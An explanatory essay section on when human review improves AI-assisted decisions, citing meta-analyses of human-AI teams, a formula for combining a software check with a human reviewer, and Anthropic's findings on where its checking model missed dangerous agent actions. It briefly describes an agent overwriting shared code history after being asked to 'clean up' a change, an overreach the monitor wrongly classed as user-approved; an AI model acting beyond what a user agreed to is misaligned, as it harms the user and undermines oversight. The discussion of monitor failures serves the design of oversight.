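### When does adding a person help?

Keeping a person involved doesn't always improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much performance varied within each experiment), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23.

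The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In a bird identification task where the AI was also 73% accurate, people alone scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

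Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers 420 papers on generative AI and shows the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from the small share of comparisons that also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding was exploratory and other differences between the experiments could explain it.

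AI agents carried out nearly all of the 2026 review, including the choice of papers. The researchers audited 30 papers at each stage as a sanity check. Even if they had found no errors in those 30, up to 10% of the papers at that stage could have contained one.

In more than 95% of the AI systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. A person who can overrule good advice can make the result worse. If a person can only block actions that the software would allow, the catch rate can't fall below the software's. Suppose that the software catches a share a of the bad actions, the person catches a share h, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they catch

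1 − (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If a software check catches 89% of the actions that should be blocked and a human reviewer catches 50%, together they catch 94.5%, as long as their misses are independent. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same cases, as Anthropic's testers and its check did. Using both also adds to the number of false rejections. Many systems let people overrule a block. Claude Code users, for example, can approve most blocked actions by hand and retry them, so a careless user can undo some of the protection.

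### The case for keeping a person

Even very accurate software can't consent on someone's behalf. It can detect that a contract renews for three years, but not whether the accounting firm wants to commit for that long. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checking model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Asking the user about that one step would settle the matter without requiring approval for everything else.

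Some decisions also need a person to be legitimate. If the police search someone's home, that person has a claim to a decision by an official who can explain it and answer for it, even if software would make fewer mistakes. This argument is much weaker when the official spends 39 seconds on the warrant, so it supports having people make fewer decisions, with enough time for each.

People's mistakes also tend to vary more than those of identical software. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same automated check, and it fails to recognise one way of wording a renewal clause. A supplier who discovers that wording can use it against all of them. If a manager at each firm also reads the contract and has a 20% chance of noticing the clause, about 200 firms will catch it, and any of them can report it to the check's developer. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that AI models from different developers may also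 make similar errors, so a second automated check might not provide the same protection. Managers can also miss the same things, especially if they all read the same summary, so at least some of them need to read the contract itself.
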